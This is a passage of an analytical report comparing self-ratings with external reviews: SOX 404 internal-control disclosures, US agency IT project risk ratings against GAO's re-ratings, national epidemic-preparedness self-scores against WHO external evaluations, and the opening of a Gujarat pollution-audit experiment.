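The types of company that did not report weaknesses suggest that difficulty was not the only reason. Rice and Weber found that companies were less likely to report an existing weakness if they needed outside capital, were large or paid their auditor more for non-audit services. They were more likely to report one if the auditor had put in more effort, or if the auditor or managers had recently changed. New auditors and managers have no earlier favourable rating to defend, like the successors who took over clients at the Argentine bank. *Why did management and auditors fail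 to identify ineffective internal controls* reached similar results using companies' first reports under the law, for 2004. It compared 56 companies that admitted material weaknesses only in an amended report with 344 that reported them initially. Larger companies and those paying relatively high non-audit fees were more likely to need the amendment.

The association with company size may have an innocent explanation, because an error has to be larger to be material at a larger company. The association with non-audit fees is harder to explain innocently, although neither study shows that the fees made auditors lenient.

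Restatements can also be used to look for false alarms. According to GAO, a 2024 report by the Center for Audit Quality, an organisation for the audit profession, found that companies with material restatements were more likely to have ineffective controls, but that a report of ineffective controls did not predict a restatement. Companies may have fixed their controls promptly, or the ratings may have been too cautious. By contrast, a 2017 study that GAO also cites found that a reported material weakness predicted that a fraud would come to light within three years, but auditors had reported a weakness beforehand in only 36 of the 127 fraud cases.

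### Estimating what exempt companies leave out

Exempt companies can more easily leave weaknesses undisclosed, and nobody has a list of the ones they omit. Researchers can estimate how many companies do this by comparing them with companies that have attestation. Suppose that 15% of companies with attestation and a certain size, profitability and complexity report a material weakness. Among 1,000 exempt companies with the same features, researchers would expect 150 to report one. If only 100 do, about 50 are probably leaving out a weakness. This method does not identify those companies. The estimate will be too low if companies with attestation also miss weaknesses, as the restatements suggest, and may be wrong in either direction if the two groups differ in ways the researchers cannot measure.

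Researchers can instead look for exempt companies that called their controls effective and later restated their accounts or admitted a weakness. This method identifies specific companies but misses those whose weaknesses never become known.

Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, estimated that the exemption saved companies $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. They based this on how much fees rose at exempt and non-exempt companies from 2003 to 2014, according to a summary by the law blog Free Writings (2018). However, they also estimated that companies with undisclosed weaknesses lost $719 million in operating performance because they did not fix them. The failure to disclose these weaknesses also delayed a $935 million fall in the companies' market value.

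While a share price stays too high, a shareholder who sells gains what the buyer loses, so the $935 million should not simply be added to the losses. The $719 million alone is still almost twice the saving in fees. That estimate depends on the undisclosed weaknesses having caused the poor performance, but bad management may have caused both.

### Exempt companies differ from the rest

A simple comparison of exempt and non-exempt companies is unreliable because exemption depends on size and age. Size is measured by public float, the market value of shares held by outside investors. The SEC figures for 2014 to 2016 that GAO reproduces show the problem.

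| Type of company | Auditor must attest | Average share with a material restatement each year |
|---|---|---|
| Public float under $75 million | No | 2.5% |
| $75 million to under $700 million | Yes | 2.7% |
| $700 million or more | Yes | 1.5% |
| Emerging growth companies | No | 4.0% |

Emerging growth companies are mostly young businesses that can keep their exemption for up to five years after listing. They may restate often because they lack attestation, or because they are growing rapidly and have inexperienced staff. The smallest companies restated slightly less often than the medium-sized ones, but this does not show that attestation has no effect. Small companies may have simpler accounts, and more restatements can be a sign of closer review, as can more audit adjustments in the Michigan study.

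GAO also examined 100 restatements from 2022 and 2023. Of the 56 exempt companies, 41 (73%) cited both ineffective controls and material weaknesses, compared with 26 of the 44 others (59%). In a sample this small, the difference could be due to chance. The companies also made these statements once they were already correcting their accounts, so the figures cannot show which group had rated its controls more honestly beforehand.

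Managers and auditors also tend to cite different problems. Audit Analytics' *SOX 404 Disclosures* reports that in 2021, managers cited a lack of trained accounting staff in 71.5% of their adverse assessments, while auditors cited it in 48.7% of theirs. This could reflect the small finance departments of exempt companies. Hiring an accountant might improve such a company's ratings more than hiring someone to review them.

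Comparing changes over time at companies of similar size can reduce the selection problem. *Is SOX 404(A) management internal control reporting an effective alternative* made this comparison among companies worth less than $150 million. The smaller ones were exempt from auditor attestation and at first did not have to rate their own controls either. After they had to begin rating them, their likelihood of a material misstatement fell significantly more than it did at slightly larger companies with attestation.

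This suggests that requiring companies to rate their own controls can make their accounts more reliable, even without attestation. But the larger companies had been subject to attestation since 2004 and may already have made the easiest repairs, leaving them less room to improve. The outcome measured was also the reliability of the accounts rather than the accuracy of the ratings, and managers can fix many problems while preparing a rating but still omit the worst one from it.

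### Whether candour is punished

Managers have little reason to report a weakness if the report will be held against them later. Rice and Weber investigated this with Biyu Wu in *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* (2015), which the American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404* summarises. They examined 659 companies that issued restatements between late 2004 and 2010. Of these, 134 had reported material weaknesses beforehand and 525 had not, though 314 of the 525 admitted a weakness when they restated. Of the companies that acknowledged a weakness at some point, 30% had reported one before restating, close to the earlier study's 32.4%.

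After the restatement, the companies that had given a warning were 5% to 10% more likely to face a class-action lawsuit and 15% to 26% more likely to lose a chief executive or finance chief. They were also about 6% more likely to face SEC action, though the evidence for this was weaker. The study accounted for the size and duration of the misstatement and the stock market's reaction. The result held even when there was evidence that the misstatement was deliberate.

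The researchers' explanation is that managers who have reported a weakness cannot plausibly claim later that they did not know about it, whereas managers who called the controls effective still can.

These results do not show that staying silent is better overall, because every company in the study had to restate its accounts. The study therefore leaves out companies that reported a weakness, fixed it and avoided a restatement, which are the ones that may have benefited from reporting it. Companies that gave a warning may also have had worse controls in ways the researchers could not measure. The law was meant to penalise companies for failing to report a known weakness, but the study found no sign that it did.

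Auditors have a similar problem, because companies apparently avoid those with a reputation for finding weaknesses. CFO Dive describes research using about 5,000 office-years of data from 885 audit offices. For each additional material weakness an office reported, its client growth over the next year was 2.2% lower and its fee growth 6.1% lower, according to a summary by the Mutual Fund Directors Forum (2019). The effect extended to clients whose own controls had received a clean opinion. This gives an auditor reason to be lenient even with a client that would accept criticism.

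These incentives may have contributed to a fall in adverse opinions during the law's early years. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* reports that the SEC suspected at the time that auditors were systematically missing weaknesses. Better controls would also have reduced adverse opinions, but Rice and Weber found that companies were reporting a shrinking share of their existing weaknesses.

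### What attestation costs and who may soon be exempt

Auditors do not bill separately for attestation, so GAO estimated its cost from changes in total audit fees at 98 companies that lost their exemption between 2019 and 2023. In the year they lost it, the median increase was $219,000, or 13%. Fees had already risen by a median of $80,000 the year before, partly because some companies pay for a trial run. In a separate calculation that adjusted for revenue, non-exempt companies paid 19% more in fees than exempt companies. GAO warns that its sample does not represent all public companies.

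Some companies expect to pay much more. One exempt biotechnology company told GAO that attestation would raise its audit fees from $500,000 to $1 million and add $400,000 in internal costs. Self-rating is also expensive. In a 2023 survey by the consulting firm Protiviti, companies with a single location spent an average of about $700,000 on internal work to comply with the Act.

Companies are currently exempt from auditor attestation if their public float is below $75 million, or below $700 million with annual revenue under $100 million. Emerging growth companies, which must have revenue below $1.235 billion, are also exempt. In May 2026 the SEC proposed to require attestation only from companies that have had a float of at least $2 billion for two consecutive years and have filed public reports for at least five years. The proposal would exempt about 81% of reporting companies, which account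 for 6.5% of the total public float.

The SEC acknowledges that attestation makes managers' ratings more reliable and that its proposal would probably sacrifice some of this benefit. It argues that lower costs would encourage more companies to list their shares and stay listed, giving investors more choice. But an earlier study by the SEC's own accountants advised against exempting medium-sized companies because attestation's benefits to investors outweighed its costs, Claims Journal reported. The law professor George Georgiev objected in a letter to the SEC (2026) that Congress had designed the exemption for emerging growth companies to be temporary, and that the proposal would make it permanent for any company that stayed below the new limits.

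The proposal was still pending in late November 2026, and A&O Shearman expected final rules in early 2027 (*The SEC's Public Company Agenda*, 2026). If the SEC adopts it, researchers will be able to study companies that lost attestation because the rules changed rather than because the companies shrank. However, companies could still pay for attestation voluntarily, and those with the most to hide would presumably be the least likely to.

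## US agencies' risk ratings of their computer projects

Since 2009, US government agencies have published risk ratings of their largest computer projects, and on several occasions the Government Accountability Office (GAO) has rated the same projects itself. GAO publishes its rating of each project beside the agency's, whereas companies and their auditors rarely reveal how each of them graded a defect.

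### How a project gets its colour

The ratings appear on the federal IT Dashboard, a public website run by the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). In 2016 it covered more than 770 projects at 26 agencies, according to GAO's *IT Dashboard* (2016). Each project has a colour for cost and a colour for schedule, which the site calculates from figures that agencies submit. A project is green if it is less than 10% off its plan, yellow if it is 10% to 30% off, and red if it is more than 30% off.

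The risk rating is a matter of judgement. The agency's chief information officer (CIO), who oversees its computer systems, scores each project from 1 (high risk) to 5 (low risk). On the scale in the IT Dashboard's *Frequently Asked Questions*, scores of 4 and 5 appear as green, 3 as yellow, and 1 and 2 as red. OMB suggests six factors to consider:

- risk management, such as whether the project has a current list of risks and plans for dealing with them
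- requirements management, such as whether the project has settled what the system must do
- contractor oversight
- historical performance against the planned cost and schedule
- human capital, meaning qualified staff and low turnover
- anything else the CIO thinks will affect success

CIOs decide for themselves what separates one score from the next. Of the 17 agencies whose procedures GAO examined, nine used all six factors. Six agencies used a formula and eleven relied on an overall judgement. The formulas also differed, as the Department of Homeland Security gave risk management a weight of 17%, while the Treasury left a quarter of the score to the CIO's discretion.

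The rating often starts lower in the agency. At the Department of Defense, the CIOs of the military services and other components propose ratings, according to GAO's 2021 report *Software Development*. The department's CIO usually accepts them unless they conflict with what the CIO's office knows about the project. The published rating is therefore a self-rating that has had a light internal check.

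Agencies have reasons to avoid rating a project red, or high risk. OMB has used the ratings to select projects for "TechStat" sessions, face-to-face meetings that can end with the agency stopping the project. A 2014 law also requires OMB and the agency to jointly review any project that stays at high risk for four consecutive quarters. CIOs also have some reason to avoid rating a risky project green, because the Dashboard shows their name and photograph and it is embarrassing if a green project fails.

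### GAO's ratings of 95 projects

For its 2016 report, GAO chose projects with at least 80% of their 2015 budget planned for development. After exclusions, 95 projects at 15 agencies remained. GAO used the CIOs' ratings from April 2015, the month its audit began, so that the audit would have little influence on them.

GAO started from each project's risk register, where staff had scored the probability and impact of every risk. It combined the two scores into one of five levels, from very low to very high, and gave the levels weights of 0, 1, 3, 9 and 27. The steep weights kept a long list of minor risks from cancelling out a serious one. GAO rated a project green if its average weight was below 3, yellow if it was from 3 to just under 9, and red if it was 9 or more. GAO's example is a register with five very low risks, one low, two moderate, one high and one very high. The weights add up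 to 43, so the average is 4.3 and the project is yellow.

GAO then looked outside the register for evidence of problems. It moved eight projects one colour towards red because more than half of their cost and schedule figures were red. It did the same for an Army communications network that the department was restructuring after a large cost overrun. The method had no equivalent step for moving a project towards green.

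| CIO's rating | GAO: green | GAO: yellow | GAO: red | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 10 | 28 | 23 | 61 |
| Yellow | 5 | 8 | 9 | 22 |
| Red | 0 | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Total | 15 | 44 | 36 | 95 |

GAO rated 60 projects as riskier than the CIOs did, 13 as less risky and 22 the same. If green counts as 1, yellow as 2 and red as 3, GAO's average rating was 0.74 higher than the CIOs'.

The two sets of ratings also disagreed about which projects were the riskiest. GAO gave a red rating to 38% of the projects that CIOs had rated green, but to only 33% of those they had rated red. Randomly shuffling the ratings would produce about 24 matches between the two sets, slightly more than GAO found. The banks in the Basel Committee's 2013 exercise at least largely agreed on the ranking.

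GAO relied partly on risk scores from the projects' own staff, so much of the gap is between those staff, who scored many risks as high, and the CIO's office, which was less worried. At the Treasury, 20 of the 26 risks in a payment system's register had high scores, but officials rated the system green because it was well run and had so far kept its risks from turning into problems. The Social Security Administration rated a project green although half its risks had high scores, and officials said that every project faced such risks.

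These officials may have been right, because a competent team can list serious risks in its register and still deliver on time. Homeland Security officials added that project managers sometimes inflate their risk scores to get management's attention.

GAO's method can also give a project a better rating when its risk register is poor. The Department of Commerce rated a National Weather Service project yellow partly because its team had listed only generic risks and had not been open about its progress. GAO rated it green because the listed risks had low scores. Adding ten very low risks to GAO's example register would similarly cut the average score from 4.3 to 2.15 and turn the project green, although the original risks would all remain.

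An agency and GAO could give a project the same rating for different reasons. Both the Department of the Interior and GAO rated a wildfire reporting system yellow, Interior because documents were missing and GAO because of the system's cost and schedule.

### Stale ratings and missing risks

GAO accepted that some disagreement was inevitable, but it identified three faults in the agencies' procedures: infrequent updates, slow processing and a failure to consider active risks. Active risks are specific threats to a project, such as a funding cut or the loss of key staff.

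Agencies had not updated 40 of the 95 ratings in April 2015. GAO's ratings matched 5 of these (13%), compared with 17 of the 55 updated ratings (31%). Defense accounted for 25 of the 40 because it updated its ratings only twice a year. Using the department's next update, from June, would have raised the number of its ratings that matched GAO's from 4 to 10. But GAO's audit was under way by then, and the department may have rated its projects more cautiously because it expected scrutiny.

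Out-of-date ratings explain some of the disagreement, but not why the CIOs were usually more optimistic. An old rating understates the risk only if the project has since become riskier. GAO's *Information Technology Dashboard* (2012) tracked 313 projects at six agencies. In March 2012, CIOs rated 68 of them as riskier than they had at first and 67 as less risky. Another 147 kept the same rating throughout, often because the system was already in routine operation.

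Slow processing affected fewer projects. The departments of Education, State and the Treasury, which had 12 of the 95 projects, could take more than a month to produce a rating, so their April ratings might not reflect the March registers that GAO used. The Treasury sometimes had to wait for contractors' invoices, and State needed one to two months to convert some cost and schedule data into the Dashboard's format.

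Seven agencies left active risks out of their ratings. Six of them checked only whether a project followed risk management procedures, such as keeping its risk register up to date. The seventh, the Department of Health and Human Services, did not consider risk at all. Under a procedural check, a project can score well for documenting its risks carefully, even if those risks show that it is about to fail. This can easily happen under OMB's guidance, because its examples of good risk management are mostly lists, plans and priorities.

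GAO's ratings matched the CIOs' for only 3 of the 23 projects at these seven agencies. GAO argued that leaving out active risks makes ratings too optimistic, but its figures suggest that the omission mainly adds noise. GAO saw more risk than the CIO in 61% of these agencies' projects, about the same as the 57% at the other agencies apart from Defense, and less risk in 26%, compared with 11% at the others. The groups are small, so these percentages are rough.

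### Ratings relative to a local baseline

The largest gap was at Defense, where GAO rated 19 of 25 projects as riskier than the department had. GAO rated 14 projects red that the department had rated green. In its written procedure, the department described its major projects as "inherently high risk" and its ratings as "assessments of relative risk" within that baseline, so green meant low risk by the standards of large military computer projects.

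A relative scale can be useful inside a department, because a manager can't set priorities if nearly every project is red. On a public website it is misleading, because readers see the department's green beside another agency's green and can't tell that the two mean different things.

The baseline explains only part of the overall gap. Without Defense, GAO still saw more risk than the agencies did in 41 of the remaining 70 projects, and the average difference falls by about a quarter, from 0.74 to 0.56 of a colour. If only the baseline differed, GAO and Defense should have ranked Defense's projects in the same order, but GAO gave red to 14 of the 19 that Defense rated green and to 3 of the 5 that it rated red.

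GAO's 2012 report provides better evidence that Defense's ratings were optimistic. The department had not given a red rating to any of the 87 projects active that March. Slides for its 2011 rating exercise mentioned a need to "balance" the ratings and warned that yellow or red could lead to an OMB review. Officials said they used red only for projects that the department had already restructured or cancelled, or planned to.

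The Defense Department had rated two late, over-budget systems as low or moderately low risk since 2009. An Air Force accounting system was two years late and about $500 million over its original estimate of $1.1 billion, and an Army logistics system was about two years late and $300 million over. Officials told GAO that the overruns were small compared with the department's total spending on computers, and that its large projects took seven years on average. By that standard, hardly any overrun would count as a serious risk. But the department's guidance called for judging each project against its own budget and schedule. GAO picked these examples from systems with known problems, so they do not show how common such ratings were.

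No one can say exactly how much of the 2015 gap came from differences in definition and how much from optimism. GAO chose its own cut-offs and did not test them against results, and strict cut-offs alone could make most agencies look optimistic. But GAO noticed that, in explaining their ratings, CIOs who saw more risk than GAO often pointed to problems outside the register, while those who saw less often played down risks that their own staff had scored as high. Optimism probably contributed, most clearly at Defense, but GAO's calculation is not enough to support its conclusion that agencies were generally understating risk.

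### Why other comparisons found more agreement

An earlier review was much more favourable to the CIOs. GAO's *IT Dashboard* (2013), released in January 2014, compared 80 ratings at eight agencies with the projects' documents. GAO judged 53 consistent with the documented risk, 20 partly consistent and 7 inconsistent. At the Social Security Administration, it found 9 of 10 ratings fully consistent, but in 2016 GAO's own ratings matched only 4 of the agency's 9.

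The difference in method probably explains much of this. The earlier review challenged the agencies' ratings, and the same documents can often support either green or yellow. In 2016 GAO re-rated the projects using a calculation that allowed only one answer for each. The samples also differed. GAO limited the 2016 sample to projects that were mainly in development, and the earlier review excluded agencies GAO had recently examined, presumably including Defense.

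The earlier review also found problems that re-rating the listed projects would not have caught. The Department of Energy had reclassified several supercomputers as facilities, and Commerce had reclassified its satellite ground systems, which removed these projects from the Dashboard. Social Security reset its projects' cost and schedule baselines every year, which could hide earlier delays and overruns. The Department of Justice downgraded a project in July 2012, but the Dashboard did not show the change until April 2013. OMB froze the public site while preparing the president's budget, leaving it without updates for 15 of the previous 24 months.

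GAO's *Software Development* (2021) compared GAO's risk ratings for 22 Defense business systems with the department's own. On the full five-point scale, GAO rated 10 systems as riskier than the department did, 3 as less risky and 9 the same. When the ratings are converted to colours, they match for 13 of the 22 systems, compared with 4 of 25 in 2015.

This apparent large improvement may reflect a change in GAO's method. GAO now took a simple average of the risks in each register, without the steep weights. Simple averages tend to pull large registers towards the middle of the scale, but very short registers can get extreme scores. A travel system whose only listed risk was high received a 1, the worst possible score, while a health records system with six high risks among 26 received a 3.

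Defense had given the health records system a 5, the safest score. The responsible official said that the system was stable and that its staff tracked risks thoroughly. One of the listed risks was a delay to the system's replacement, but a delay would not stop the existing system from working. GAO acknowledged that its method gives a worse rating to projects that record more high risks, even though their staff may be managing those risks more carefully. The department's public ratings were six to eight months older than the risk registers.

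### Whether agencies changed their ratings

GAO made 25 recommendations in 2016 and has since marked all of them as implemented. Agencies finished the last of the changes in 2023. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, now includes the average probability and impact of a project's risks in its ratings. GAO wrote that the new ratings "should better reflect" the risks. It based this on the agencies' new procedures and did not report rating the 95 projects again.

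The recommendation on stale ratings became easier to meet after the 2016 report, because OMB dropped its requirement for monthly updates and GAO then checked whether agencies were updating most ratings at least twice a year. Homeland Security had disagreed with the recommendation, but GAO marked it as implemented because 82 of the department's 97 projects met the looser standard.

After the 2021 comparison, GAO asked Defense to reconsider the ten ratings that showed less risk than GAO's. GAO later reported that two had changed. A medical logistics system moved from low to moderately low risk, which is still green. The Air Force accounting system moved from medium to moderately high risk, which is red. Defense had rated the same accounting system low or moderately low risk in 2012, when it was already two years late, and green in 2015, when GAO rated it red.

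Apart from individual examples, GAO did not compare the ratings with how the projects turned out, so its reviews do not show whether the CIOs' ratings or its own better predicted failure. A researcher could start by comparing later overruns on the 23 projects that CIOs rated green and GAO rated red with those on the 10 that both rated green. If the CIOs were too optimistic, the 23 should have done noticeably worse. The comparison would need each project's original budget and schedule, because an agency can erase an overrun from the Dashboard by resetting the baseline. Performance data would also help, but they are incomplete. GAO's 2022 review of 25 Defense systems found that the department had reported progress on only 77 of 172 performance targets.

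## Countries' scores for their own readiness for epidemics

GAO and the agencies disagreed partly because they had no common scale, but countries and the experts who review their readiness for epidemics come much closer to having one. The International Health Regulations, a legal agreement among 196 countries, require each country to be able to detect and contain outbreaks that could cross borders, and to report on its progress every year. Since 2016, many countries have also invited experts to visit and score much the same abilities in a Joint External Evaluation. A high score means a country is well prepared, so a country that scores itself too high is understating its risk.

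The World Health Organization (WHO), which oversees the regulations, at first relied on countries' own reports. In 2015, when Ebola threatened to spread from West Africa, its regional offices sent teams to check whether other countries could handle an imported case. *Joint External Evaluation* (Bell, Tappero and colleagues, 2017) describes the results for the Eastern Mediterranean region. In their annual reports, 84% of the countries visited had reported emergency plans for ports, airports and border crossings, but the teams found such plans in only 30%. Every country had reported a committee linking the relevant ministries, but the teams found such a committee in only 25% of them.

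A committee either exists or it doesn't, so differences in judgement can't easily explain gaps this large. But the teams used a checklist written for Ebola, so they might not have counted plans that countries had made for other emergencies.

### How each score is produced

*Improving global health security through implementation of the National Action Plan* describes how Sierra Leone arrives at its annual scores. At the end of each year, officials responsible for health, animals, the environment and national security meet for two or three days, with support from WHO and other partners. Small groups discuss each indicator and the evidence for it, then recommend a score to the whole meeting, which decides by consensus.

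An external evaluation also begins with the country scoring itself. According to WHO's *International Health Regulation (IHR) Joint External Evaluation (JEE) Country Implementation Guide* (2017), national experts fill in the evaluation form and send it to the visiting team with supporting documents. The team then spends about a week in the country, with four days for discussion and one for visits to places such as laboratories and airports. For each indicator, an expert asks the country's representative to propose a score and justify it, and the group tries to agree on the score. If they cannot agree, the team leader decides and the report records both positions. The country approves the final report before WHO publishes it.

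The guide states that the process is "not an audit or an inspection". The visitors mostly question the country's proposed scores, with one day set aside for verification. Their own scores may stay close to the country's because they have already seen the proposals. *Implementing Joint External Evaluations of the International Health Regulations (2005) capacities*, which covers all 47 countries in WHO's African region, reports that teams had little time to check local capacities. Some important border crossings were hundreds of miles from the meeting, and national officials were sometimes called back to their offices during the discussions.

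The scoring rules are stricter than the procedure. In WHO's *Joint external evaluation tool* (2022), scores run from 1 (no capacity) to 5 (sustainable capacity), and a country must meet every requirement of one level before moving to the next. For example, a country at level 2 for legal instruments has catalogued the laws it needs to carry out the regulations. At level 3 it has also found and filled the gaps in its health laws, and at level 4 it has done the same in all other sectors. A country with excellent health laws but outdated livestock laws therefore stays at level 3. Countries must also support their answers with documents.

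### The gap under the old questionnaire

In the first comparisons, external scores were much lower than countries' own scores. *Measuring Global Health Security* (Tsai and Katz, 2018) found that they were 1 to 1.5 points lower on the five-point scale among 32 countries with both scores for the same year. *Is countries' transparency associated with gaps between countries' self and external evaluations* (Tsai and Turbat, 2020) found a similar difference using 74 external evaluations. The gap from the 2016 self-scores was widest for responding to outbreaks, at about 1.75 points. It was about 1.5 points for emergency preparedness and for diseases that spread from animals, but only 0.3 for staffing. These are differences between group averages, and more countries had reported their own scores than had received an external evaluation.

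Until 2017 the two instruments were also scored differently. The annual questionnaire had 256 questions and produced percentages, which the researchers divided by 20 to get a score out of 5. If it listed ten requirements for laboratories and a country met eight, the country would get 80%, or a 4. But if one of the two missing requirements was necessary for level 3, the visiting experts would have to give the country a 2, even if they agreed with every answer on the questionnaire.

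Tsai and Turbat tested whether countries were exaggerating. They expected smaller gaps in countries with strong civil liberties, where journalists and the public could expose a false claim, but these countries tended to have larger gaps. When the researchers analysed civil liberties and development together, only development was clearly associated with the gaps, and more developed countries had about three times the odds of a large gap. This is evidence against deliberate exaggeration as the main cause, though not strong evidence, because a country that gives itself low scores has little room to be marked down.

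### Why the gap narrowed

In 2018 WHO replaced the questionnaire with a form on which countries choose one of five levels for each of 24 indicators. *Improvement in annual reporting of self-assessments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (Kandel, Chungong and Mahjour, 2019) compares countries' scores with those from external teams before and after the change. In 2017 countries gave themselves an average of 75 out of 100, and the external teams gave them 56. The gap ranged from 9 points for border crossings and ports to 30 for outbreak response, and the correlation between the two sets of total scores was 0.59. In 2018 the countries' average was 53.2 and the external teams' was 52.6, with a correlation of 0.87.

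The two years covered different countries, but a less prepared group would have lowered both averages. The external average fell by only about 3 points, while the average self-score fell by 22. Most of the change therefore came from how countries scored themselves, and the new form is the obvious explanation. If so, clearer definitions removed a gap that many people had blamed on self-interest.

Countries' self-scores had already fallen for every capacity between 2016 and 2017, when they were still using the questionnaire, so the new form can't be the whole explanation. Tsai and Turbat suggest that countries had learned a stricter standard from the evaluations, or that they became more cautious because visitors might check their claims. The Argentine loan officers also became more candid when they expected a successor to see their clients.

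Some of the close agreement in 2018 may come from countries repeating the external score. A government that agreed on a 2 with visiting experts in May is likely to report a 2 in December, and in Sierra Leone, participants in the annual workshop fill in both forms. Agreement that arises this way would not be independent evidence that either score is right.

### The newest comparison

WHO revised both instruments again after the Covid-19 pandemic began. The 2021 self-assessment form has 35 indicators instead of 24. The 2022 edition of the external evaluation separates financing from legislation and adds questions about support for vulnerable groups.

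*Estimating global public health security preparedness capacity* (Bishowkarma, Bell and colleagues, 2026) compared 108 pairs of self-scores and independent reviewers' scores for 93 countries. The self-scores were on average 13 points higher on a 100-point scale, or about two-thirds of a level. Both scores in each pair came from the same year, which rules out most real changes in capacity as an explanation.

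| Period | Self-assessment | External evaluation | Evaluations | Matched indicators | Average excess of self-scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2016 to January 2018 | Questionnaire | First edition | 52 | 11 | 20 points |
| February 2018 to December 2020 | First edition of new form | Second edition | 31 | 9 | 8 points |
| July 2022 to December 2023 | Second edition of new form | Third edition | 22 | 28 | 6 points |

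The table leaves out a period during the pandemic with only three evaluations. The near-perfect agreement that Kandel and colleagues found in 2018 did not last, but the gap remained much smaller than under the questionnaire. Changes in the indicators do not explain the improvement, because among the nine that appeared in every edition, the number with a statistically significant gap fell from seven to one.

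Over the whole period, the widest gaps were in early warning of outbreaks, emergency response and infection control in hospitals, where countries scored themselves more than 20 points higher than the evaluators did. In the African region, which supplied 56 of the 108 pairs, the average gap was 11 points. It was 23 points in South-East Asia and 8 in Europe, partly because seven of South-East Asia's ten evaluations took place while countries still used the questionnaire, compared with five of Europe's fifteen. The gap was about 11 points in both the poorest and the richest countries, so income made less difference than Tsai and Turbat's result suggests.

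In the latest period, 25 of the 28 indicators showed no statistically significant difference between self-scores and evaluation scores. But with only 22 evaluations, the study could easily miss a real gap of a few points on a single indicator, and the self-scores were still 6 points higher on average. The researchers also found close agreement for countries with low scores and took this as confirmation that those countries have real weaknesses. Some of that agreement follows from the scale, which runs from 20 to 100. Two scores that average 30 can differ by at most 20 points, while two that average 60 can differ by 80. All the researchers work for WHO, which designed both instruments.

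The annual form and the external evaluation share a vocabulary, but their indicators only partly match. *Evaluating implementation of International Health Regulations core capacities* (Razavi, Collins and colleagues, 2021) identifies counterparts in the external evaluation for 23 of the 24 indicators on the 2018 form, but classes only 13 as direct matches. For the other ten, the external evaluation tended to require more detail. For example, the form has one indicator on communicating with the public in an emergency, while the external evaluation has five. A country could therefore score higher on the annual form simply because the form requires less.

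### Whether the external scores were more accurate

A lower score is not necessarily more accurate. Bishowkarma and colleagues acknowledge that there is no gold standard for measuring preparedness, and that an external score depends partly on who is in the team. Governments also have a say in both scores, and their incentives may differ between the two. The annual report shows whether a government is meeting a legal duty, so the government may want to look compliant. WHO presents the external evaluation as a way to attract donors, so the government may want to look in need of help.

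The scores were poor predictors of how countries fared in the Covid-19 pandemic. *The Global Health Security Index and Joint External Evaluation score for health preparedness are not correlated with countries' COVID-19 detection response time and mortality outcome* tested the external scores and a separate preparedness ranking, the Global Health Security Index. Neither was a useful guide to how soon a country detected its first case or how many people died. The external scores had a weak positive correlation (0.37) with deaths per million, so countries that scored better had, if anything, more recorded deaths. A later study of 96 countries, *Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases mortality*, also found that the external scores had limited value for predicting Covid-19 outcomes.

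One objection is that better-prepared countries count their dead more completely. Suppose two countries each lose 1,000 people per million, but the better-prepared one records 90% of its deaths and the other records 30%. The official figures would be 900 and 300 per million, and the better-prepared country would appear to have done three times as badly. Bishowkarma and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ledesma and colleagues, which found that better-prepared countries had more complete data on infections and deaths.

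Age also complicates the comparison, because Covid-19 was far more dangerous for old people and the rich countries that tend to score well have older populations. Jain, Sharp and colleagues (2022) adjusted for age, wealth, health spending and access to care in *Joint External Evaluation scores and communicable disease deaths*. Bishowkarma and colleagues list that study, and an analysis of 177 countries in the *Lancet*, among those that found no clear association between preparedness scores and Covid-19 outcomes. Age alone therefore does not seem to explain that result.

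The results also depend on when deaths are counted. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared scores on that index with death rates in the larger European Union countries and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores had higher death rates, with a correlation of 0.52. The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, so countries with higher scores had lower death rates, as one would expect if preparedness saved lives. The sample is small, and the index is not the external evaluation, although the two are closely correlated. Still, the reversal is a reason not to rely on studies that stopped counting deaths in mid-2020.

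The scores track outcomes better for other diseases. In the study of 96 countries, those with higher external scores had lower death rates from other infections. *Analyzing self-evaluation capacity scores related to infectious disease control* cites research on outbreaks between 2010 and 2016, in which a 10% higher self-score was associated with 14% to 20% fewer disease threats crossing borders. Wealth could partly explain both results, because rich countries can afford better laboratories and also have healthier populations.

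None of these studies tests whether the external score predicts an outcome better than the same country's self-score, so they don't show whether review improves accuracy. Such a test would now be difficult because the two scores correlate at 0.87, which means they put countries in nearly the same order and will predict almost equally well. One score could still be higher than the other, but judging which level is more accurate would require knowing how many deaths or how long a delay a score of 3 should imply, and nobody has established that.

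The Ebola missions, which checked for particular plans and committees, are the best evidence that outsiders can correct an overstated self-score. WHO also encourages countries to run simulation exercises and to review their response after real outbreaks. These can show whether a plan exists and whether it works, but they are voluntary, like the external evaluation.

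## Pollution audits in Gujarat when the reviewer's pay and selection change

Companies choose and pay the auditors who test their financial controls, and audit offices that report more weaknesses tend to win less business. In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what happens when the reviewer no longer depends on the client. Their two-year experiment studied the private auditors who report factories' emissions in the Indian state of Gujarat. The researchers could check an auditor's reading by sending someone else to measure the same chimney or drain.

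### How factories chose their auditors

In 1995 farmers sued the state government for failing to stop factories from dumping waste into an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). The state's High Court responded by ordering highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. 3ie is an organisation that supports evaluations of development policy, including this experiment.

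Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. An audit team visited for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled the air and waste water, and sent its findings to the plant and the Board. As safeguards, the court required the Board to recertify teams every two years and allowed it to strike off those that filed false reports. The court also limited each team to 15 plants a year and barred audit firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row.

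Even so, regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The Board did not trust the reports, so it gave them only a cursory review. Factory owners then asked the High Court to abolish the audits because the Board was not following up on them, but the court refused.

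### What the repeat measurements showed

Towards the end of the experiment, the researchers sent staff from engineering colleges to repeat auditors' measurements at plants still under the ordinary system. The legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust in boiler smoke, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the limit, but the college staff found 59% above it.

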